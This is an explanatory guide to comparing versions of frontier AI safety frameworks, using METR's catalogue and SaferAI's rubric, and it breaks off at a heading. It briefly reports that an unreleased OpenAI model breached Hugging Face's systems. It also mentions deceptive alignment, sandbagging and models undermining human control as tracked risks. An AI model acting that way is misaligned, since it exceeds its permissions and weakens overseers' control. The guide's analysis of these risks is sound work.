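# How to judge whether a revised frontier safety framework is stronger or weaker

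## Safety frameworks and what changes in a revision

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will tell whether its most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if they could. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, when METR updated its catalogue *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

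Most of the public argument concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their developers meant these documents to change. OpenAI called its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. Outsiders have to work out whether each new version is stronger or weaker than the one it replaces.

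### The parts of a framework

A framework usually starts from threat models, which are plausible paths from something a model can do to catastrophic harm. The most common in METR's catalogue are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each path, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model needs more protection than it already has. The developer finds out how close a model is to the threshold through evaluations, which are tests run before release and often during training and after release too.

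When a model crosses a threshold, the framework requires safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. Others limit what users can do with the model, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon. Most frameworks also set out what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready, which is typically to halt release and sometimes to halt development. A section on governance covers who makes these decisions, who checks them and how the company may amend the framework.

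Safety frameworks centre on conditional promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of risk the company tracks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it could break into a wide range of well-defended systems by discovering weaknesses nobody knew about and building attacks on them, with no human directing it step by step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required the company to add stronger safeguards.

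Good practice in older industries would add a stated risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this weak or missing at all twelve developers. A developer without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, so outsiders comparing versions of its framework have no fixed standard for judging whether the accepted risk has risen.

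Developers organize these parts differently from one another and from one version to the next. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, periodic risk reports and governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. To find out what happened to a promise in an older version, a reader often has to look under a different heading.

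### Versions to date

The dates below come from the developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each list their framework versions online, and OpenAI dates its documents on the first page.

| Year | Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 (19 September) | Beta (18 December) | – |
| 2024 | 2.0 (15 October) | – | 1.0 (17 May) |
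| 2025 | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | 2 (15 April) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (22 September) |
| 2026 | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) | – | 3.1 (17 April) |

Anthropic's list still ended at version 3.4 in mid-November 2026. Google DeepMind's ended at 3.1 in late July, and an outside inventory from September lists nothing newer. OpenAI's entry is the most likely to go out of date. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December.

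Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework amended a single footnote, and version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Version 3.4 looks like a minor release, but with it Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research and stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance be able to read its unredacted risk reports.

Developers sometimes change a framework without changing its version number. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and found nine cases in which a developer had replaced the file under an existing version label with one containing different text. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired font. But in March 2025 Meta replaced its version 1.1 with a narrower text that no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones.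 Copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few weeks apart could therefore contain different commitments.

### Why the direction matters

Until recently, only concern for its reputation held a developer to its framework, but California and the European Union now use frameworks in regulation. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but add that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose models.

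Under SB 53, a company writes much of the standard to which the state will hold it, so if it loosens the text, it has less to violate. An auditor or journalist who checks the company's conduct against the current version likewise accepts every earlier change, including those that nobody noticed.

Both regimes attach duties to the revision itself, which Zhu sets out:

- Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days. The statute does not define a material modification.
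- Under the EU Code, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office must have the update within five business days.

Californian developers answer to the public, while signatories of the Code answer to a regulator. Neither has to list each commitment it changed. A company can therefore meet both duties and still weaken a commitment, provided that it gives a reason and the remaining text covers what the law requires.

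The reason a company gives for a revision may say little about what changed. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", doesn't mention that the interval had doubled. The EU Code's minimum is also once every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have replaced its own stricter rule with the legal minimum.

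The law also complicates the comparison by giving developers reason to write a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, in which it promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. It still describes its better-known policy as voluntary, including in its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). A commitment that disappears from a developer's better-known document may have moved to the other one, perhaps in weaker words, so a fair comparison requires checking both before recording a removal.

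Developers can have good reasons to revise a framework. Threat models improve, tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a rule that seemed sensible in 2023 may be unworkable three years later. But Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without changelogs and stated reasons.

### Four meanings of "stronger"

Developers like to describe their revised frameworks as stronger. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements", and Google DeepMind announced its version 3.0 under a title beginning with "Strengthening". The claim can mean at least four things, and OpenAI's rule on Critical cyber capability is a convenient example for telling them apart.

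Suppose OpenAI had at first promised only to *consider* safeguards during development, and then changed the wording so that it *will* have them. The revised commitment is more binding. The company can no longer choose whether to act, and outsiders can tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It could leave the rule unchanged and add another area of risk, such as harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind already covers. The framework would then cover more risks, but its existing promises would be no stronger or weaker.

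A different edit would change the threshold at which safeguards apply. If OpenAI removed the condition that the model works without anyone guiding each step, a less capable model would meet the definition and the safeguards would take effect sooner. Lowering the threshold in this way would strengthen the framework, though a reader could easily mistake it for a weakening.

Most people care about whether the risk has gone down, and revising a framework's text does not settle that. The answer also depends on whether the company does what it wrote, whether the safeguards work, and how dangerous the models have become. A company can also do more than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release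 of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it, but nobody could have predicted a pause from that permission alone.

These meanings can conflict within a single change. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and in version 2.0 it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The new wording is weaker, but whether the change increased risk is much less clear. If hurried testers were missing abilities that patient ones would find, fewer and better tests might well be safer, at least while models improve slowly enough for a six-month gap not to matter. Revisions are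 even harder to compare, by any method, when a developer adds whole categories of risk but becomes vaguer about what it will do in each.

### Level and change

How good a version of a framework is and how it differs from the previous one are separate questions. Stelling and colleagues addressed the first by scoring each framework against 65 criteria, with results ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. These scores help compare companies, but they go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that had scored 34%.

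Scoring both versions of a framework against a rubric and comparing the totals gives some indication of change, but it can miss dropped commitments. Suppose a framework meets five of ten criteria. If the next version drops one of those five and meets a new one, the score is still five, even though the developer has removed a commitment. The score also stays the same if the developer drops a commitment that no criterion covers. Zhu considered measuring revisions with a rubric but rejected it for this second reason, and instead tracked individual commitments from one version to the next.

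Following commitments has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't measure how strong the framework was to begin with. Cohere could strengthen every commitment in its framework and still promise less than Anthropic would after a revision that weakened its own. A regulator deciding whether a framework is adequate needs to know how strong it is, while a reader who wants to know whether a company is backing away from its promises needs to know what changed.

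Counting edits does not measure how much a framework has changed. Anthropic published version 3.1 with a redline, a copy of the new text with every alteration marked. Zhu judged six of the fifteen marked passages to be editorial, such as a new date or an inserted word. The other nine amounted to five material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment requires, of whom, when, how strongly or with what consequence. Four weakened an existing commitment and the fifth was an addition. Another 56 commitments stayed the same.

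## Comparing which elements and risks each version covers

The simplest way to compare two versions of a framework is to list the topics each one covers and see which were added or removed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provides a list of topics to check. This comparison needs no scoring, but deciding whether a version covers a topic is harder than it looks.

### How METR built its list

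For the first edition, in August 2024, METR identified eight themes shared by the three detailed frameworks then available, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It briefly defined each theme, explained why it matters and quoted the relevant passages from each developer. The November 2024 edition kept the same themes and developers, but quoted version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which had come out the month before.

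By March 2025 there were twelve frameworks. METR now used its themes as a checklist and looked for them in the nine newer documents. It also split one heading, on halting development and deployment, into two, which is how eight elements became nine. The March 2025 edition reports how many of the twelve frameworks contain each one:

| Element | What it refers to | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
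| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of the model's dangerous abilities | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will hold back a release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building the model | 7 |
| Capability elicitation | Testing in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
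| Evaluation frequency | When and how often the developer tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the framework | 10 |
| Update policy | How the developer will revise the framework | 12 |

METR's December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, uses newer texts, including OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. It also puts the matching passages of the EU Code and SB 53 beside each element.

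METR describes and quotes the frameworks in its catalogue but does not score them or say whether any revision was an improvement, so any conclusion that a framework became stronger or weaker is the reader's own. METR also warns readers on its index page, *Published company policies*, not to take a listing as an endorsement.

METR's list is made from what developers have in common, so it also can't include what they all leave out. It has no heading for risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues found was widely neglected. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft already had all nine elements, so a later comparison of elements could show that they had dropped some but not that they had added any. Most of the information about their revisions has to come from comparing the risks they cover.

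### Turning the list into a grid

A reader can build the comparison in four steps.

1. Get the full text of both versions.
2. Write out the rows: the nine elements, then the risks. Each risk should be as narrow as the narrower of the two versions makes it. If the old version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) together and the new one separates out nuclear weapons, they need separate rows.
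3. For each version, find the passage that justifies marking a row as present, and note its page. If there is no such passage, mark the row absent.
4. Read off the rows that changed, once you have checked that nothing has merely moved.

Developers name many risks without setting thresholds for them. Anthropic did this with cyber operations in the policy METR quotes, promising to investigate the capability and decide on thresholds later. METR explains such cases in a separate sentence. A grid needs a third mark for them, besides present and absent, because a risk without a threshold cannot trigger any safeguards.

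Comparing two editions of METR's catalogue is not a reliable substitute for the first step. METR's March 2025 table leaves NVIDIA out of the companies with conditions for halting development, while the December edition quotes NVIDIA under that heading on "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Readers can't tell from the two editions alone whether NVIDIA had changed its text or METR had changed its reading. The December edition also defines Google DeepMind's category of machine learning research as "risks of the misuse of models" that speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework contains no such definition, so METR probably carried it over from an earlier version.

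### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

The table below compares the risks in versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and includes two rows for provisions that changed. For version 2.0, it draws on METR's March 2025 edition.

| Row | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Present | Present | None |
| Cyberattacks | Present | Present | None |
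| Machine learning research | Present | Present | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Present, as "exploratory" | Gain |
| Misalignment | Present, as deceptive alignment | Present, as "illustrative only" | Unclear |
| Review before large internal deployments | Absent | Present, for machine learning research | Gain |
| Explicit option to put work on hold | Present | Absent | Loss |

Harmful manipulation means misusing a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, on a scale that could cause severe harm. The new row has some force despite its exploratory label. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for harmful manipulation as for CBRN and cyber risks. It also promises not to release a model that reaches the threshold until the responsible internal body has approved a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk far enough.

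Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the new version to collaboration with outside experts, lessons from applying earlier versions, and evolving best practice. It later said the manipulation threshold was meant to help it track models that people could misuse for manipulation. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this purpose (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described the following March, researchers measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two forms of steering, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour.

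The change on internal deployment is easier to miss because it adds no risk domain. In version 2.0, the company required an approved safety case before it made a dangerous model generally available. In version 3.0, it extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that reach a threshold for machine learning research. It reasons that the kinds of deployment through which these models can cause severe harm differ from those for models that outsiders might misuse. A system that speeds up AI research could be dangerous inside the company before any customer can use it.

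Misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is harder to mark as a gain or a loss because the text supports either reading. Google DeepMind now warns that models reaching the research thresholds may be better able to undermine human control, and it counts misalignment among the factors a safety case must consider. But the wording of the misalignment section became more tentative. Version 2.0 described automated monitoring of a model's reasoning as "an effective mitigation", while version 3.0 calls it "one possible mitigation". The company also sets no conditions for accepting the risk, because it considers its approach to misalignment too new.

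The one loss is small. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in version 2.0 that said its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". METR still quotes version 3.0 under both of its headings on halting, using the conditions a model must meet for further development or deployment, so nothing changed on METR's nine elements. A reader who wants an explicit statement about stopping would record a loss, but the removed sentence only said that the company might pause, which it can do anyway.

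The grid supports Google DeepMind's description of version 3.0 as its "most comprehensive approach yet", which is a claim about coverage only.

### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to compare, because the company changed its categories as well as their number. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Version 2 tracks three and lists five more as "research categories", and persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI's explanation for the research categories, reprinted in the December 2025 edition, is that some capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere. When it announced version 2, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through terms of service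 that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and through its investigations of misuse.

Splitting the old categories to match the new ones gives nine rows:

| Risk | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, under CBRN | Research |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Absent |
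| Automated AI research | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked, as AI self-improvement |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research |
| Long-range autonomy | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research |
| Sandbagging (underperforming on tests) | Absent | Research |
| Undermining safeguards | Absent | Research |

The row for long-range autonomy involves some judgment. The beta version had no category of that name, but OpenAI graded models on whether they could complete long chains of actions, so "tracked" seems fairer than "absent".

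Whether coverage grew or shrank depends on whether a reader counts OpenAI's own categories or the rows of the grid, and on whether they treat a research category as coverage. A reader could easily make both choices without noticing.

| | Counting research categories | Counting tracked categories only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own categories | 4 → 8 | 4 → 3 |
| Rows of the grid | 7 → 8 | 7 → 3 |

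The number of OpenAI's own categories appears to double if research categories are included, largely because OpenAI split existing ones. Model autonomy became three categories and CBRN became two, but these splits added no new dangers. The only additions are sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

The drop from seven rows to three is probably the most informative figure for judging what binds OpenAI. The company sets its High and Critical thresholds only for tracked categories, so a model could become good at replicating itself without crossing any threshold for that ability. Still, the drop overstates the loss if OpenAI was right that nobody could measure some of these capabilities well. A threshold offers little protection if no test can show that a model has crossed it, and naming sandbagging as a problem may do more for safety than keeping a vague grade for autonomy.

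### How the counts mislead

Merging categories lowers the count of risks, whereas splitting them raises it. METR lists five risks for Google DeepMind's version 3.0, but the company counted four, leaving out misalignment as exploratory. In version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it combined misalignment with machine learning research and again counted four. Anyone following METR's count would see a fall from five to four, even though version 3.1 added a misalignment threshold for stealth and situational awareness, with conditions the company must satisfy before it develops or deploys the model further. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that this was the company's only version without a press release, so people who rely on announcements could have missed the change.

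The number of domains a framework covers can stay the same even when the domains change, just as a rubric total can stay the same when the scores behind it change. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework both covered four domains, but version 2.0 dropped autonomy (models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware), added deceptive alignment, and widened biosecurity to CBRN.

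Even when every row is right, a grid that marks only whether an element is present doesn't show how strong it is. For example, xAI gets the same mark for capability thresholds in March and December 2025, though its thresholds changed substantially. METR credited nine companies, including xAI, with capability thresholds in March, but xAI's document was a draft with placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of virology skills. By December, xAI had committed to real limits, including that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release.

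The same problem can hide a weakening. Under conditions for halting deployment, the March 2025 edition quotes a rule from OpenAI's beta version: only models whose risk was "medium" or below after safeguards could be deployed. For version 2, METR quotes two passages under that heading, which say that OpenAI's internal safety advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend others, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Both editions include OpenAI text under the heading, but the quoted text changed from a limit on release to a procedure for deciding about it. Rubrics such as SaferAI's, which also has criteria on risk coverage, grade the content of an entry as well as its presence.

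Finding a dropped risk in another document doesn't show that it is still covered as strictly, as the case of persuasion illustrates. Under the beta version, a model that still scored "high" on persuasion after safeguards could not be released. The measures OpenAI named are its terms of service, which govern what customers may do with a model, and investigations, which find people who have already misused one. The fairest entry in the grid is probably "moved", with a note that neither measure would stop a release. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework is another place to look, because the EU Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess.

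## Scoring versions against a rubric

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria with a scale for scoring each one. Reviewers can use it to distinguish vague promises from precise ones, which they can't do with a grid. The most detailed rubric applied to safety frameworks so far comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues used this rubric to produce the scores mentioned earlier.

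### How SaferAI marks a framework

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It sorts them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk could turn into harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers risk tolerance, and the thresholds meant to keep risk below it.
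- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards, evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what the public gets to see.

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is that the developer defines its risk tolerance at least in words. To meet it, a framework must state a tolerance for each domain. The tolerance can be expressed as, for example, economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a biological weapon, but a described scenario is enough. Two further criteria require probabilities and a fully numerical tolerance, respectively.

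The scorers then choose one of seven marks:

| Mark | What the framework does on the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Doesn't mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses part of it, with little detail |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | Addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addresses it comprehensively, including edge cases |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

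SaferAI put the marks closer together at the ends of the scale because it thought distinguishing nothing from almost nothing took more precision than separating scores in the middle. A developer can therefore reword a middling passage quite a lot without changing its mark.

Frameworks score lower for discretionary language such as "we may consider" than for commitments such as "we will". SaferAI's reason is that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk appears, and they can't do that if the company hasn't said what it will do.

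One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies. SaferAI published over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, with quotations from the frameworks, so a reader who disagrees with a score can check the passage it was based on.

SaferAI scores only the framework itself and gives no credit for model cards (the reports that accompany a model's release) or research papers. A research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework is supposed to bind the company in future. Counting these other documents would also have favoured companies that publish a lot.

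### From marks to a total

The score at each level is a weighted average of the scores below it:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. SaferAI set the weights by its own judgment of how much each practice matters.

Google DeepMind's score for risk identification shows how this works. SaferAI gave the company 75% for covering the known risks and 10% for explaining which ones it left out. These count equally, so the average is 42.5%. The search for unknown risks scored 0% and risk modelling scored 13%. The three parts have weights of 40%, 20% and 40%:

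0.4 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 13 = 22.2

The company's other three dimensions scored 21%, 27% and 11%. Because all four dimensions have the same weight, the total is a simple average:

(22 + 21 + 27 + 11) / 4 = 20.25

SaferAI reports this as 20%. Its summary table lists governance as 12% instead of 11%, which would make the average 20.5%, so rounding probably explains the difference. Other discrepancies are larger: OpenAI's risk analysis score is 28% in the main table and 25% in the appendix, and Google DeepMind's drops from 21% to 18% between the same two tables. Given these discrepancies, a change of a point or two in a total is too small to mean much.

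Developers can meet a few of the criteria by either of two routes, and SaferAI counts only the higher score. To score well on protecting model weights, for example, a developer can define its security measures and prove that they are sufficient, or it can commit to strong checks by a third party. This is fair to companies that rely on outside auditors, but it can hide a loss when a framework changes. If a developer scores 50% by one route and 25% by the other, it could delete everything about the weaker route and still score 50%.

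### The 2025 scores

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and the text xAI released in August 2025. The document titles below and OpenAI's version number come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which gives version numbers for only three of the twelve frameworks.

| Developer | Document | Total | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
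|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
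| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

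The median score is 18%. SaferAI expected low scores, since it was comparing a young field with industries that have had decades of practice. It also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

To see what was achievable, SaferAI calculated the total score of an imaginary framework with the best mark any company had earned on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54% in the abstract and the results, 51% in the conclusion and 52% in the appendix. The ceilings for the four dimensions (47%, 39%, 54% and 75%) average 53.75%, so 54% is probably the right figure.

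The ceiling also helps show where a revision could most easily raise a score. In governance it is 75%, while the median company scores 20%, so a developer could gain a lot by copying its peers. G42, for instance, promises an annual external audit and scores 90% on that criterion. In risk analysis, the best passages combined reach only 39%. SaferAI suggests that companies may be ignoring existing governance practices, whereas some risk analysis methods may still have to be invented.

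### Following a revision through the rubric

Google DeepMind and xAI both replaced their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, so SaferAI re-scored the criteria that the new texts affected. It lists five changes in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, all of which lowered its score.

One of them concerns safety cases. In version 2.0, the company wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company no longer commits to an update or mentions red-teaming and threat model revisions as the way to produce one. SaferAI lowered its mark on the risk treatment criterion for monitoring whether safeguards still work.

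SaferAI still gives Google DeepMind 75% for this kind of monitoring, the highest mark of any developer, and quotes the weaker sentence as its evidence. Most other developers had written less. The mark can have fallen by at most 25 points, and anyone who saw only the new score would think the passage was a strength.

The effect on the total is smaller still. SaferAI also lowered Google DeepMind's mark for defining its risk tolerance, partly because version 3.0 lets the company take competitors' models into account when it decides on release. That criterion makes up a third of its group. The group has a weight of 80% in the section on risk tolerance, the section has 35% of its dimension, and the dimension has 25% of the total:

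1/3 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

A fall from 100% to 0% on this criterion would lower the total by 2.3 points, so a fall from 25% to 10% would lower it by only about a third of a point, which is lost in rounding.

The criterion for covering known risks counts for 5% of the total, more than twice as much as the criterion for risk tolerance or the one for capability thresholds. Suppose a developer adds a new area of risk and its mark for coverage rises from 50% to 75%, which adds 1.25 points to its total. Suppose it also becomes vaguer about its risk tolerance and its capability thresholds, so that its mark for the first falls from 25% to 10% and its mark for the second from 50% to 25%. These changes subtract 0.35 and 0.55 points, so the total still rises by about a third of a point.

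Something like this may have happened at Google DeepMind. SaferAI published a total of 20% for the company in July 2025, two months before version 3.0 came out, and the total was still 20% after re-scoring. Rounding could partly explain the unchanged total. But SaferAI also notes that Google DeepMind was the only developer to cover all four risk areas SaferAI looks for, and one of those, harmful manipulation, was new in version 3.0. xAI's total fell from 18% to 16% over the same period, after it replaced a draft with a final text that contained more discretionary language.

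Anyone using the rubric on a revision should therefore report which criteria went up and which went down, and treat the total as secondary. SaferAI's published reasoning makes this fairly easy. A reader can check whether the passages SaferAI quoted for each criterion are still in the new version, and rescore only the criteria whose evidence has changed. The reader also has to search separately for new passages, because the earlier quotations don't cover them.

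### SaferAI's verdict on Anthropic in 2024

SaferAI had used ratings to judge a revision once before. At the beginning of October 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024, in TIME) described SaferAI's first round of ratings, which scored six companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, the only "moderate" rating. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and xAI scored 0.

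Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released version 2.0 of its framework. SaferAI called the update a step backwards and reportedly cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to about 1.9. It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions of thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative ones. The small cut reportedly moved Anthropic from the "moderate" category to "weak", alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

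Anthropic saw the same change as progress. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described "a more flexible and nuanced approach" and listed new capability thresholds and better ways to judge safeguards among the improvements. It also said Anthropic was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The two sides agree that the policy became more flexible but disagree about what a framework is for. If it is mainly a tool for a company to learn how to manage new risks, adjustable thresholds are useful, and rigid rules written too early could do harm. If outsiders are supposed to hold the company to it, each adjustable term leaves them less to check. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both purposes and don't choose between them. But a rubric that takes marks off for discretion in effect puts accountability first, so someone who prefers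 the first purpose could agree with every mark and still reject the verdict.

Critics of a revision can also remember the old version as better than it was. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant contrasted the old policy's predefined evaluations with ones that employees would now "design and run on the fly". Another replied that the old policy had not specified any evaluation in full detail or suggested that Anthropic would design its tests before a training run. Scoring both versions against the same checklist is a good way to settle such disputes, because the scorer has to find the relevant passage in the old version too.

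### Why the 2024 and 2025 ratings are not a series

Converting the 2024 grades to percentages can be misleading. Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 becomes 44% and its 1.9 becomes 38%, so its 34% in 2025 looks like part of a steady decline. Semafor encouraged this kind of comparison when it reported that SaferAI "ran the same analysis" in both years, and that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind after previously scoring half as much.

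SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 scores are not comparable because, by its own account, it assessed different material in each round. In 2024 it looked at everything the companies had published, including research and the system cards that document individual models. In 2025 it looked only at frameworks. A company with a lot of published research and a vague framework could therefore score lower in 2025 even if its framework had not changed.

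The narrower scope probably helps explain how Meta passed Google DeepMind. Meta had no framework in October 2024 and published one the following February, so it gained from the change just as Google DeepMind lost credit for its other publications. SaferAI says Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases.

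The scale also changed, from five points to percentages, and the number of companies doubled. SaferAI drew its 65 criteria from a paper that came out in 2025, so the first round can't have used them in their published form. Neither 2.2 nor 1.9 can therefore be usefully compared with 34%. The two earlier scores can still be fairly compared with each other, because SaferAI made the cut within weeks and under the first system.

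SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed to track companies through future updates, but as of early December 2026 it appears not to have scored any newer versions. Anthropic released version 3.0 after the assessment closed. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 adds a lower tier of capability levels and more detail about its risk management, which might well raise its marks. Of these three companies, only OpenAI still has the framework that SaferAI scored.

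A new score for Anthropic might surprise people who followed the argument over version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues note that the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, a change that drew a lot of attention. Their rubric has a criterion for putting development on hold when safeguards aren't ready, and its weight works out as follows:

0.2 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

So even if Anthropic had dropped from full marks to zero on that criterion, its total would have fallen by 3.25 points. Better scores for audits and risk modelling could make up for that. Whether they should depends on how much weight each criterion deserves, and others may not share SaferAI's judgment about that.

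### Presence and quality

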